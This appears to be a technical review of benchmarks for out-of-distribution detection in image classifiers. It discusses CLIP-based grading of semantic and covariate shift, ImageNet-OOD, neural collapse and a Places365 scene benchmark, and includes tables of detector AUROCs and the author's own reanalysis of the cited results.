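WordNet distance and severity levels give one grade to a whole class, but images of the same class can differ a lot in difficulty. One picture labelled "athlete" may show a runner far away on a track, and another may show mostly a T-shirt, which is a known class. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore grades each image separately.

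Long and colleagues compare the question "is this image novel?" with the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, yet taking grain after grain eventually leaves no heap, and no single grain makes the difference. In the same way, they argue, no exact amount of difference from the training images makes an image novel. Class labels give a sharp answer, but often a poor one. "African bush elephant" counts as novel although "African elephant" is known, and a picture labelled "food" may show corn, another known class. Long and colleagues propose to measure how far each image has shifted from the training images and to leave open where novelty begins.

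The heap paradox fits some of these examples better than others. The athlete's T-shirt and the corn are labelling problems, which a careful person can fix by looking at the pictures, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did. It is closer to a real matter of degree how different a butterfly must be to count as a new kind. A working detector still needs a threshold, so the paradox changes how to test detectors more than how to use them.

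### Splitting a feature into meaning and style

The measure uses features from CLIP, the network that places images near matching captions. Distance between ordinary CLIP features mixes up meaning and style, so a drawn monarch might lie as far from the photographed monarchs as a different butterfly does. To separate the two, Long and colleagues multiply each feature f, a list of l numbers, by an l × l matrix W. They treat the first half of the result as the semantic part and the second half as the covariate part:

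f(sem) = first l/2 numbers of f·W

f(cov) = last l/2 numbers of f·W

They learn W from text alone, because text is easy to edit. Each training step compares three phrases, for example "a photo of a monarch", "a drawing of a monarch" and "a photo of a gasket". The objects come from the ImageNet-21K labels and the wordings from a list of prompts written for CLIP. In the semantic half, a change of style should matter less than a change of object, so training lowers this *triplet loss*:

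L(sem) = dist(photo of monarch, drawing of monarch) − dist(photo of monarch, photo of gasket) + α

Here dist is the cosine distance, and α is a margin by which the second distance should exceed the first. A matching loss for the covariate half swaps the two distances. A third term keeps W close to *orthogonal*, which means that it only rotates or reflects the features. Lengths and angles then stay the same, and the inner product of any two features f and g splits exactly into two parts:

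f · g = f(sem) · g(sem) + f(cov) · g(cov)

The matrix therefore rearranges the information in CLIP's features without discarding any. Because CLIP aligns images with text, Long and colleagues apply the same matrix to image features.

They checked the split by classifying ImageNet-1K images with each half. The full features were 70.1% accurate, the semantic half 67.5% and the covariate half 7.3%. On known classes shown in unusual styles, the semantic half did slightly better than the full features (66.8% against 64.8%). They conclude that the covariate half contains very little meaning, but 7.3% is still about 73 times the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so it retains some meaning.

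Splitting the numbers evenly between the two parts is also a choice, and so is the list of prompts. The covariate half covers style, lighting and image processing. Backgrounds count as semantic because ImageNet-21K has classes such as "beach" and "snow", so a monarch butterfly photographed on snow could get a higher semantic grade than one on a flower.

### Sixty-four cells

An image's semantic shift is its distance to the closest training image in the semantic half:

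D(sem) = min over training images t of dist(x(sem), t(sem))

The covariate shift D(cov) is calculated the same way in the other half. In practice, Long and colleagues measure the distance to the tenth-closest training image, so that one odd neighbour can't determine the grade. They divide each distance into eight levels and sort the ImageNet-21K images into the resulting 64 cells. Each cell serves in turn as the novel set, with the ImageNet-1K test images as the known set. Unlike severity levels, the cells are the same for every detector.

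The cell with the smallest semantic shift and the largest covariate shift is empty, while the largest cell has 840,241 images. The two shifts are correlated in this collection, although Wang and colleagues describe them as independent axes. From the published counts, the correlation between an image's two levels is about 0.63, and the average semantic level rises from 2.1 at covariate level 1 to 7.8 at covariate level 8. Unfamiliar things may really tend to appear in unfamiliar kinds of picture, or some of the correlation may come from semantic information left in the covariate half.

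The counts also suggest that the known classes are still in the test. The cells contain 11,582,723 images altogether, exactly as many as one release of the cleaned ImageNet-21K, which Ridnik and colleagues list as having 11,060,223 training images and 522,500 test images. Vaze and colleagues removed the ImageNet-1K classes, but Long and colleagues apparently did not, so the test would include over a million images of known classes. Most of these would fall in the lowest semantic levels, and the classifier would have trained on many of them.

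This is consistent with the heap argument, which doesn't require deciding which images are novel. But an AUROC near 0.5 at level 1 may be partly due to the detector correctly accepting known images, and the AUROC would rise less from level 1 to level 8 if all the graded images came from novel classes.

### Slopes and average performance

Long and colleagues tested eight methods on one ResNet-50 classifier. Four are the softmax score, ODIN, the Mahalanobis score and the nearest-neighbour score. Of the other four, ASH removes most of an image's internal activations before computing the logits, and DICE keeps only the most important weights in the last layer. RankFeat removes the strongest single pattern from the features. GradNorm uses gradients, which measure how strongly an image would change the network's weights in further training.

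To summarise each curve, they average the AUROC over the cells at each semantic level and compute two numbers from the eight averages a(1) to a(8). The *correlation* between level and AUROC measures how closely the curve follows a straight line. The *sensitivity* is the size of the slope of the best-fitting line:

sensitivity = | Σ (a(i) − ā) × (i − 4.5) | / Σ (i − 4.5)²

where ā is the mean of the eight averages. A curve can have a high correlation and still be almost flat. GradNorm's correlation is 0.91, but it gains only 1.27 points per level, where a point is 0.01 of AUROC. Multiplying the sensitivity by seven gives the change that the line implies between level 1 and level 8:

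| Method | Points per semantic level | Over seven steps | AUROC, whole collection | AUROC, larger semantic shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 6.64 | 46.5 | 0.654 | 0.787 |
| Softmax | 5.59 | 39.1 | 0.680 | 0.795 |
| ASH | 5.56 | 38.9 | 0.723 | 0.837 |
| ODIN | 5.26 | 36.8 | 0.741 | 0.849 |
| DICE | 4.52 | 31.6 | 0.694 | 0.789 |
| Mahalanobis | 3.50 | 24.5 | 0.523 | 0.589 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | 8.9 | 0.701 | 0.730 |
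| RankFeat | 0.79 | 5.5 | 0.573 | 0.590 |

Long and colleagues report that most methods gain nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest, with GradNorm and RankFeat as the exceptions.

A steeper slope doesn't mean better detection. The nearest-neighbour score has the steepest slope, but ODIN has a higher AUROC both on the whole collection and on the larger shifts. Even GradNorm, whose curve is nearly flat, beats the nearest-neighbour score on the whole collection. If each line passes through its score's overall average at the middle of the scale, the nearest-neighbour line runs from about 0.42 at level 1 to 0.89 at level 8, and the softmax line from about 0.48 to 0.88. Part of the nearest-neighbour line's steepness therefore comes from its very low value at level 1, which would make sense if level 1 contains many training images, since these tend to look more familiar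 than new test images.

Long and colleagues take higher semantic sensitivity to mean a better method. That is reasonable if a detector should accept the images at level 1 and flag those at level 8. But a detector that rises from 0.3 to 0.7 has the same sensitivity as one that rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and one that scores a perfect 1 at every level has a sensitivity of zero. The methods' ranking also depends on the performance measure. When the measure is the share of novel images accepted at the threshold that passes 95% of known images, ASH has the steepest slope, at 7.75 points per level against 6.68 for the nearest-neighbour score.

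Covariate shift had a smaller effect, mostly in the opposite direction. Softmax lost 1.95 points per covariate level, the nearest-neighbour score lost 2.18, and ODIN lost 0.46. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change of style makes it harder for the classifier to extract the meaning of an image, including signs that it shows something new.

Missing cells probably make both effects look smaller than they are. Long and colleagues leave out cells with too few images, so the averages at high covariate levels come mainly from images that are far away in meaning, which makes them easier to flag. The averages at low semantic levels come mainly from images in familiar styles, which are easier to flag than images with the same meaning in less familiar styles. Comparing methods only within rows and columns where every cell has enough images would avoid this.

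### Generated images and strong changes of style

ImageNet-21K contains few drastic changes of style, so Long and colleagues also made a synthetic test set. They combined ImageNet-21K labels with 51 style templates, such as "stained glass", "pixel art" and "papercut", and sorted the prompts into 64 cells of the same kind. The image generator SDXL-Turbo then produced 5,000 images for each cell, so no cells were missing.

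On these images, strong changes of style often helped detection. The table gives the change in AUROC points per level, with a minus sign where detection got worse:

| Method | Semantic, ImageNet-21K | Semantic, generated | Covariate, ImageNet-21K | Covariate, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 6.64 | 3.30 | −2.18 | 1.71 |
| Softmax | 5.59 | 2.33 | −1.95 | 0.23 |
| ODIN | 5.26 | 2.71 | −0.46 | 0.72 |
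| Mahalanobis | 3.50 | 2.71 | −1.98 | 2.91 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | 2.85 | −0.56 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.83 | −1.03 |

The Mahalanobis score responded slightly more to style than to meaning, with implied changes over seven steps of about 20 points for style and 19 for meaning. This is a fault in a detector of novel classes, since a monarch shown in papercut style still belongs to the monarch class. But the test counts every generated image as novel, so flagging one because of its style raises the AUROC. ImageNet-FS-X, a test set from *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, also includes known classes with covariate shifts, so flagging them lowers the detector's score.

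The semantic slopes fell for most methods because detection improved at the low levels. Long and colleagues think the classifier picks up patterns typical of generated images, whatever the images show. This makes the style result harder to interpret, since some styles may contain more of these patterns than others.

*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, a later paper by the same researchers, found a similar effect with images that did not come from a generator. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise 300 kinds of object in five of the six styles in DomainNet, a collection that shows the same objects in every style. When the missing style was Quickdraw, which consists of rough sketches, the softmax score separated the known objects in the new style from those in familiar styles with an AUROC of 0.804. When it was clip art, the AUROC was 0.530, barely above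 chance. The style that was easier to detect was also harder to classify, with 14.5% of the sketched objects named correctly, compared with 61.7% of the objects in clip art.

### Why two of the curves are nearly flat

Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm and RankFeat may rely on low-level features that CLIP does not extract. They did not test this, and their other results are evidence against it for GradNorm. On generated images, GradNorm gains 2.85 points per semantic level, more than softmax does, so it can respond to the kind of meaning CLIP measures. In the later experiments, GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.728 on the Hard ImageNet split of Vaze and colleagues and 0.939 on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs. This 21-point gap is more than twice what the flat curve implies between levels 1 and 8, although the two sets differ in more than meaning.

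Another possible cause is the number of objects in a picture. Long and colleagues point out that GradNorm tends to flag images for which the classifier spreads its probability evenly, as it may when a picture contains several objects. Many ImageNet-21K images contain several, while the generated ones usually show one, and Long and colleagues use this difference to explain why GradNorm performed worse overall on the generated set. If pictures with several objects occur at every semantic level, they could also flatten GradNorm's curve on ImageNet-21K.

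Image preparation could have a similar effect. Ridnik and colleagues squeezed every picture in their cleaned collection to a fixed size, which distorts its proportions, whereas ImageNet-1K pictures are usually cropped. If Long and colleagues tested on the squeezed copies, a detector sensitive to the distortion would flag images at all levels, including those of known classes. Running GradNorm on identically prepared images would show whether the difference in preparation matters.

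### Is CLIP a fair referee?

Long and colleagues, who call CLIP a "referee", object that the classifiers Galil and colleagues use to grade difficulty are trained only on the known classes and may be unreliable on novel ones. They assume that CLIP's training data is broad enough to cover everything in the test. The scale then depends on how well CLIP represents the images. If CLIP barely distinguishes viceroys from monarchs, viceroys will get a low semantic level even though they are a different species, and a detector that flags them will appear to flag images that have hardly shifted.

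CLIP seems to miss fine detail. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared it with DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions or labels. On one test with closely related classes, a nearest-neighbour detector using DINOv2 accepted 17.2% of the novel images at the usual threshold, while the CLIP-based detector accepted 29.9%. A CLIP scale may therefore be least reliable for the hardest novel classes. Closeness in CLIP features also does not guarantee that images look alike. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), the editing method whose pictures came closest to real ones in CLIP features ranked third when a panel of vision-language models judged how convincing they were.

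*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) comes closest to a recheck with other encoders. It grades whole test sets, not single images, by several distances in CLIP features and repeats this with three versions of CLIP. For the distances that compare images with images, the three versions put the test sets in much the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. The distance between images and class names was unstable, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier never used it alone.

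This is moderately good news for the ImageNet-21K cells, which depend on distances between images, though the matrix W comes from text. It is worse news for the generated set, because Long and colleagues graded those prompts by the distance between their text features and the features of the training images. All three encoders are versions of CLIP, so they may make the same errors. A stricter check would be to grade the same 11.6 million images with a network trained without captions, such as DINOv2, and count how many change level.

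Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that the best scores changed with distance. On convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, scores based on the gap between the classifier's top outputs did best on near sets, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on farther ones. On vision transformers, other scores did best. Long and colleagues tested only a ResNet-50, so their slopes may not hold for other classifiers.

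### Detection also depends on how the classes are divided

The later paper by Long and colleagues describes a limit that no distance between images can capture. Suppose each known class k forms a round cloud of points with its centre at μ(k), and all the clouds have the same spread. The *semantic difference space* contains all the directions in which the centres differ:

S = span{μ(1) − μ(2), μ(2) − μ(3), …}

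Long and colleagues prove that, under certain training assumptions, a linear classifier ignores every direction at right angles to S. If a novel class differs from a known one only in those directions, the classifier gives both the same distribution of outputs, however far apart they are.

They tested this with artificial four-dimensional data in which the known classes differed only in the first two dimensions. When a novel class differed from a known one only in the last two, the softmax AUROC was about 0.5. When it differed in one of the first two, the AUROC was about 0.79. The limit applies to scores computed from the classifier's outputs. A score that measured distance in the original four dimensions would have easily detected the larger hidden shifts, but they didn't include such scores in this test. For deep networks, they regard the theory as a conceptual extension, not a full description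 of training.

The same effect appears in photographs of dogs. Long and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to tell 100 dog breeds apart. They trained another on 99 other classes plus a single "dog" class that merged all 100 breeds. They then tested how well the energy score separated images of the 100 familiar breeds from images of 26 unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC was 0.762 with the first network and 0.522 with the second.

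Merging the labels does not change any image's CLIP features, so the distance from an unfamiliar breed to the nearest familiar dog is essentially the same in both tests. Detection still falls almost to chance, although the 99 extra classes are another difference between the two networks. The second network is arguably right to accept the unfamiliar breeds, since they are dogs. To reflect this, a CLIP scale would need to take into account the list of known classes as well as the training images.

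Long and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the difficulty comes from the network's features and how much from the score. They froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on its features to separate known from novel images, using labelled examples of both. On the Hard ImageNet split, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.968, while the best of ten confidence scores reached 0.772. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs of the known classes, the probe reached only 0.665. The features of the Hard classes therefore contain much more information about novelty than current scores use. But the probe, like the ensemble of Winkens and colleagues, learned from labelled novel images, which a real detector doesn't have.

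## Equal distance, unequal detection: the ImageNet-OOD experiment

Long and colleagues probably counted many images of known classes as novel in their CLIP grades. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, avoided this by choosing their novel classes by hand. They compared the novel images with pictures of known classes in unusual styles, such as cartoons and origami, that were just as far from the training images. If detection depended only on distance, detectors would do equally well on both.

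### Choosing 637 classes by hand

Yang and colleagues started from the cleaned ImageNet-21K and, like Galil and colleagues, removed the known classes and all their ancestors and descendants. They also removed every living thing, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones. For example, its "herbivore" class contains pictures of cattle, but cattle do not appear below it in the hierarchy. The resulting set has no viceroys, so it can't test the fine distinctions between species that are often the hardest.

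This left 5,074 candidates, and checking each against 1,000 known classes would have taken over five million comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore looked only at siblings of known classes, meaning classes that share a direct parent, as "coffee maker" and "oven" do with "microwave". That reduced the comparisons to 13,831 pairs, from which they picked 1,000 classes that were easy to tell from their known siblings.

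They then removed classes that a broader reading of the known ones would cover. For example, a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, which makes it unclear whether a cat should count as novel.

Classes can also overlap in appearance. WordNet places "aqualung", a diver's breathing apparatus, far from "scuba diver", but nearly all the aqualung pictures show a diver wearing one. Violas and violins are hard to tell apart unless they are side by side, so ImageNet's labellers may have mixed them up. Yang and colleagues looked for such cases by inspecting the 1,000 images closest to the ImageNet-1K validation images in a ResNet-50's feature space. The final set, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

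The selection took 20 hours and the final review took six. If the review covered all 31,807 images, it averaged about 0.7 seconds per image, so some known objects probably remain in the backgrounds. The check with ResNet-50 features may also have removed some of the images that are hardest for a ResNet-50, which would make detection look slightly better at short distances.

### Why "basin" ends up at the hardest level

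Yang and colleagues criticise the severity benchmark of Galil and colleagues for including "basin" as a novel class although "lakeside" is a known one. Many pictures of the two are indistinguishable, so a good classifier will confidently label such a basin as a lakeside. That answer is reasonable, but the benchmark counts it as a failure to detect a novel class.

Sorting by confidence makes this problem worse at level 10, the top level. Suppose 500 of 11,000 novel classes look just like a known class. A random group of 1,000 classes would contain about 45 of them, but level 10 could contain nearly all 500 because they get high confidence. If the AUROC is 0.5 on these classes and 0.8 on the other 500 at that level, the AUROC for the whole level is 0.65. The same 500 classes would lower the pooled AUROC over all 11,000 by at most 0.023. A small fault in the class list can account for much of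 the drop at level 10.

Many other test sets have the same fault. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 images from each of eleven others, as they had for the severity benchmark, and the table compares some of the results:

| Test set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (wildlife) | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Hard | 41.6% |
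| Severity benchmark | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the class lists. For instance, the largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly coincides with the known class "mushroom". Other images happen to include a known object, such as a plate in a picture of a table knife.

The Easy split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark contains more known objects than the Hard split, by over three standard errors. If these objects are about equally prominent in both splits, they lower the AUROC more on the Easy classes, so the real gap in difficulty is larger than the 0.05 to 0.06 that Vaze and colleagues measured.

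Known objects can also distort comparisons between scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images containing known objects from their Species sample and retested a vision transformer. The share of novel images accepted fell by 25.6 percentage points with the softmax score and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis score, so the contamination had hurt the Mahalanobis score more.

Their own set, NINCO, has 64 hand-checked classes and is probably cleaner than ImageNet-OOD. But 35 of the classes come from Species and only one from ImageNet-21K, so the images may differ from the training images in style as well as meaning. Researchers still use both sets, for example in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

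### One hundred groups of each kind

Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-R for pictures of known classes in unusual styles. It contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other depictions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes. They measured the distance from each image in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD to the closest ImageNet-1K image, then divided each dataset into 100 groups of images at similar distances.

The distances come from a *self-supervised* network, which learns from images without labels. It trained on PASS, a collection of photographs meant to replace ImageNet, so it had no information about which classes are known. A separate ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet-1K in the usual way, supplied the confidence scores. Yang and colleagues computed the AUROC of each group against ordinary ImageNet-1K images and fitted a straight line to each set of 100 points:

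AUROC = β × distance + α

They did this for softmax, energy and two newer scores. ViM finds the main directions in which the training features vary and treats a large component outside them as a sign of novelty. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing a score such as energy. The table gives the fitted slopes β and intercepts α, with 95% intervals for α of two standard errors on each side:

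| Score | Slope, restyled | Slope, novel | Intercept, restyled | Intercept, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.804 (0.790–0.818) | 0.791 (0.777–0.805) |
| Energy | 0.012 | 0.052 | 0.862 (0.850–0.874) | 0.767 (0.755–0.779) |
| ViM | 0.114 | 0.163 | 0.812 (0.802–0.822) | 0.701 (0.687–0.715) |
| ReAct | 0.154 | 0.515 | 0.738 (0.724–0.752) | 0.402 (0.370–0.434) |

All the slopes are positive, but most have standard errors of about 0.01, so the softmax slopes and the energy slope for restyled images are indistinguishable from zero. (The standard error printed for ViM's slope on novel images, 0.121, is probably a misprint.) With softmax, images further from the training set were no easier to flag. Long and colleagues found a rise of nearly 40 points with their CLIP grades, perhaps partly because their lowest levels contained known classes.

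For energy, ViM and ReAct, the intervals for the intercepts do not overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that these scores respond more strongly to a change of style than to a new class at the same distance. The intercepts are a poor measure of the size of this difference, because they give the fitted AUROC at a distance of zero and the two lines have different slopes.

It is more useful to compare the lines at the typical distance of a novel image. A fitted line passes through the average of its points, so the average AUROC on novel images gives their average distance. Across 13 networks, energy and ViM had average AUROCs of 0.799 and 0.798 on ImageNet-OOD. If this ResNet-50 is typical of them, the average distance is about 0.6 on both lines. At that distance, the fitted AUROC is higher for restyled images than for novel ones by 0.07 with energy, 0.08 with ViM and 0.12 with ReAct, but only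 0.01 with softmax. ReAct's gap is much smaller than the 0.34 between its intercepts, and its two lines cross at a distance of about 0.93.

The result depends on whether the self-supervised network measures both kinds of change on the same scale. Its training method, MoCo v2, trains it to give similar features to recoloured, blurred and cropped copies of the same picture. Its distances may therefore understate changes of style, so that a restyled image has changed more than a novel one at the same measured distance. That could explain part of the gap for all the scores. But softmax shows almost no gap on the same groups, so energy, ViM and ReAct seem more sensitive to style than softmax.

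### Known objects that detectors flag anyway

Classifiers often mislabel cartoons and sketches, and a flag is useful when they do, so the newer scores could be defended for flagging such images. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at images the classifier labelled correctly. They set each threshold to flag 75% of the novel images and counted how many correctly labelled images it also flagged. The corrupted images are ImageNet-1K pictures with added blur, noise and similar damage.

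| Score | Ordinary | Corrupted | Restyled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Max-logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |

Max-logit and softmax perform about equally well on ordinary images, but max-logit wrongly flags many more restyled images as belonging to new classes. In a butterfly survey, max-logit would send more correctly identified drawings of monarchs for a person to check, without finding more viceroys.

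Even zooming in on a photograph can have this effect. Yang and colleagues started with a photograph of an ostrich, a known class, which the classifier labelled correctly with almost 100% confidence. All four scores ranked it above 99% of the novel images. After they zoomed in, the classifier still labelled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, and softmax ranked it above 95.3% of the novel images. Energy ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. This is a single picture, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

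They also tested networks with random weights, which have learned no classes. A detector using such a network should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on any set of images. This was true for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to flag blurry images as novel and accept noisy ones as familiar. The scores therefore respond to some low-level image properties even without training. But this cannot explain the results on ImageNet-R, because detectors using untrained networks tended to accept restyled images as familiar, whereas those using trained networks flagged them as novel.

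### Small gains on the clean classes

Yang and colleagues also compared ImageNet-OOD with OpenImage-O, a set of novel images from another collection. These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K:

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Max-logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
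| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 |

ViM's 0.043 lead over softmax on OpenImage-O disappears on ImageNet-OOD, and max-logit's lead shrinks from 0.033 to 0.007. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller change of style in ImageNet-OOD. They show that the images that ViM flags but softmax accepts often look like textures, and that OpenImage-O has many such images. But ImageNet-OOD also differs in content. It contains no living things and consists of close relatives of known classes, so harder classes could explain some of the lost advantage.

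Max-logit's remaining gain comes entirely from known images that the classifier gets wrong. In a separate breakdown, the probability that a correctly classified known image scores above a novel one was 0.863 with max-logit and 0.869 with softmax. For misclassified known images, the probabilities were 0.618 and 0.547. Accepting more of the classifier's mistakes raises the AUROC for novel classes, but it is undesirable if the detector should also catch errors. When Yang and colleagues counted misclassified images as ones to flag, softmax did best, with 0.869 against 0.841 for max-logit.

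### Does neural collapse hide similar classes?

The two scores based purely on feature distance, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour, did much worse than softmax on ImageNet-OOD. One possible cause is *neural collapse*, which happens when training continues long after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training images. The last-layer features of each class gather more tightly around the class average, and the averages spread out until they are equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages, measured from their common centre, is then −1/(C − 1). For 1,000 classes the cosine is about −0.001, so the angle is almost a right angle.

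Collapse could make a novel class hard to detect if it resembles a known one. If an insect classifier can tell its known butterflies apart without the black line on the viceroy's hindwing, training doesn't reward it for representing that line. Its viceroy features may then fall in the monarch cluster, where a distance score wouldn't flag them as novel. This is related to Long and colleagues' semantic difference space. Under complete collapse, the features vary only in the directions that separate the known classes, so even a score based on feature distance would miss any other difference.

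Detection gets worse only if viceroys move closer to the monarch average relative to monarchs the network has not seen before. Tighter clusters alone are not enough, because if collapse halved every distance, the images would keep their order and the AUROC would stay the same. It matters that the monarchs are unseen, because test images usually cluster less tightly than training images.

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, offer some evidence for this. Their score measures how much of a feature vector h lies in the main directions of the training features:

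NECO(h) = ‖P h‖ / ‖h‖

where P projects h onto those directions. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and house numbers as the novel images, a ResNet-18 reached an AUROC of 0.886 with NECO, 0.800 with Mahalanobis and 0.773 with softmax. With CIFAR-10 as the novel classes, softmax did best with 0.754, while NECO fell to 0.703 and Mahalanobis to 0.559. Ben Ammar and colleagues explain that the CIFAR-10 images lie much closer to the known clusters. They go too far in describing the CIFAR-10 labels as part of CIFAR-100, since the two sets share similar classes but not the same ones. The similarity is what makes the result relevant here.

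Their main finding appears to contradict the hypothesis, but it relies on an average over all novel images, which can hide where each class lies. As training continued, the average feature vector of the novel images became nearly perpendicular to the averages of the known classes, which should make novel images easy to separate. Suppose, however, that 100 known classes have averages at right angles to one another, and that ten novel classes each land exactly on a different known average. The overall novel average then has a cosine of 0.32 with those ten known averages and zero with the other 90. The mean cosine is 0.03, close to perpendicular, although every novel class sits on a known cluster.

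Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, give stronger evidence against blaming collapse. Their networks, trained on 100 ImageNet classes, had an early stage designed to resist collapse and a later stage designed to encourage it. They measured collapse by the variation within classes relative to the variation between them, so lower values mean stronger collapse. In VGG17, an older convolutional design, this value was 2.175 for the early stage and 0.393 for the later one. The later stage accepted fewer novel images at the usual threshold, 65.1% compared with 87.6% averaged over eight test sets, and 67.7% compared with 85.0% on NINCO.

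Stronger collapse therefore generally went with better detection, though not always. A version with a shallower later stage had slightly stronger collapse, at 0.375, but accepted 87.4% of the novel images. On a set of closely related aircraft types, both stages of the main network accepted almost the same share, 99.7% and 99.0%, as one might expect if the aircraft fell on a known cluster. Harun and colleagues used the energy score, so their results do not show how collapse affects distance-based scores.

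Yang and colleagues' results suggest that similar classes are only part of the problem. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour methods were already 0.086 behind softmax on OpenImage-O, and fell 0.150 and 0.205 behind, respectively, on ImageNet-OOD. New classes that overlap known clusters might explain why the gap widened, but the gap on OpenImage-O probably has another cause.

The distance formula also matters. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues got their best result with the Mahalanobis score and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. With the same transformer, the nearest-neighbour score did much worse than softmax. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores used the same features, so feature collapse alone cannot explain why one did so much better than the other.

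## Places365 and ImageNet: when word meaning and appearance disagree

Yang and colleagues left a novel class out of their test when a known label also fit its pictures, as "lakeside" fits many pictures of a "basin". Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept such classes but counted them as known. They wanted to tag social media pictures with an existing classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365. For that purpose a label only has to be acceptable, so it is useful to tag an ImageNet "alp" as "mountain" or a "mountain tent" as "campsite".

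The usual test with two collections removes the classes whose names appear in both and treats the rest as novel. Recalcati and colleagues found 32 names shared by Places365 and ImageNet-1K, which left 968 novel ImageNet-1K classes. "Bed" is then novel and "bedroom" known, although almost every picture of a bedroom shows a bed. Matching by name also misses shared classes that are written differently. In a later analysis, "shoe shop" didn't match "shoe_shop" because of the underscore, and "carousel" didn't match the Places365 spelling, "carrousel". If the 32 shared names were found the same way, a few known classes stayed in the test as novel.

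### Three sets from WordNet and two by hand

Recalcati and colleagues set out to sort the ImageNet classes into known, near and far, but their final sets only separate known from novel. They made three of the sets with WordNet. Garcea (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness and Interpretability in Computer Vision AI*, describes the procedure:

1. Match each Places365 label to one or more WordNet synsets, by hand where the automatic matching fails.
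2. Compare each ImageNet class with all of these synsets, using three similarity formulas, and keep the highest value from each formula.
3. Rescale the values from each formula to run from 0 to 1, and average the three.
4. Choose a threshold that separates known from novel.

Keeping the highest value grades each class by its nearest known class, which avoids the problems of adding up distances to all of them. The three formulas depend mainly on the path between two synsets. Path similarity is the inverse of the path's length, and Leacock-Chodorow similarity is a logarithmic version that takes the depth of the hierarchy into account. Wu-Palmer similarity looks like Lin similarity, but with depth in the hierarchy instead of information content:

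Wu-Palmer(a, b) = 2 × depth(LCS) / [depth(a) + depth(b)]

Garcea reports thresholds of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, chosen by experiment. They give 56, 90 and 140 known ImageNet classes. The thresholds probably apply to a distance, such as 1 minus the similarity, because raising a similarity threshold should reduce the number of known classes.

Choosing the path-based formulas also took some judgement. Garcea tried three other formulas, including Lin similarity, but kept the path-based ones because they were better at finding shared classes and came closer to expectations.

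For the other two sets, Recalcati and colleagues labelled the classes by hand. They counted an ImageNet class as known if it appears in Places365 or is an object typical of one of its scenes. This gave 356 known classes, over two and a half times as many as the loosest WordNet threshold. They also added pictures from SUN397, another scene collection, and graded its 397 classes from 0 to 3. Grade 0 means the class has the same name as a Places365 class, grade 1 means it has a similar meaning, grade 2 means its pictures usually contain features typical of a known class, and grade 3 means it is unrelated. One set counts grades 0 and 1 as known, and the other also includes grade 2.

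### The one-class detector drops from first to last

Recalcati and colleagues compared softmax, max-logit and ODIN with a one-class detector. This detector takes features from one layer of the scene classifier and learns a boundary around those of the known images, without training on novel ones. The AUROCs were:

| Test set | Softmax | Max-logit | ODIN | One-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.948 | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.998 |
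| ImageNet without shared names | 0.644 | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| WordNet, threshold 0.40 | 0.640 | 0.689 | 0.648 | 0.709 |
| WordNet, threshold 0.45 | 0.634 | 0.681 | 0.638 | 0.702 |
| WordNet, threshold 0.50 | 0.623 | 0.663 | 0.623 | 0.695 |
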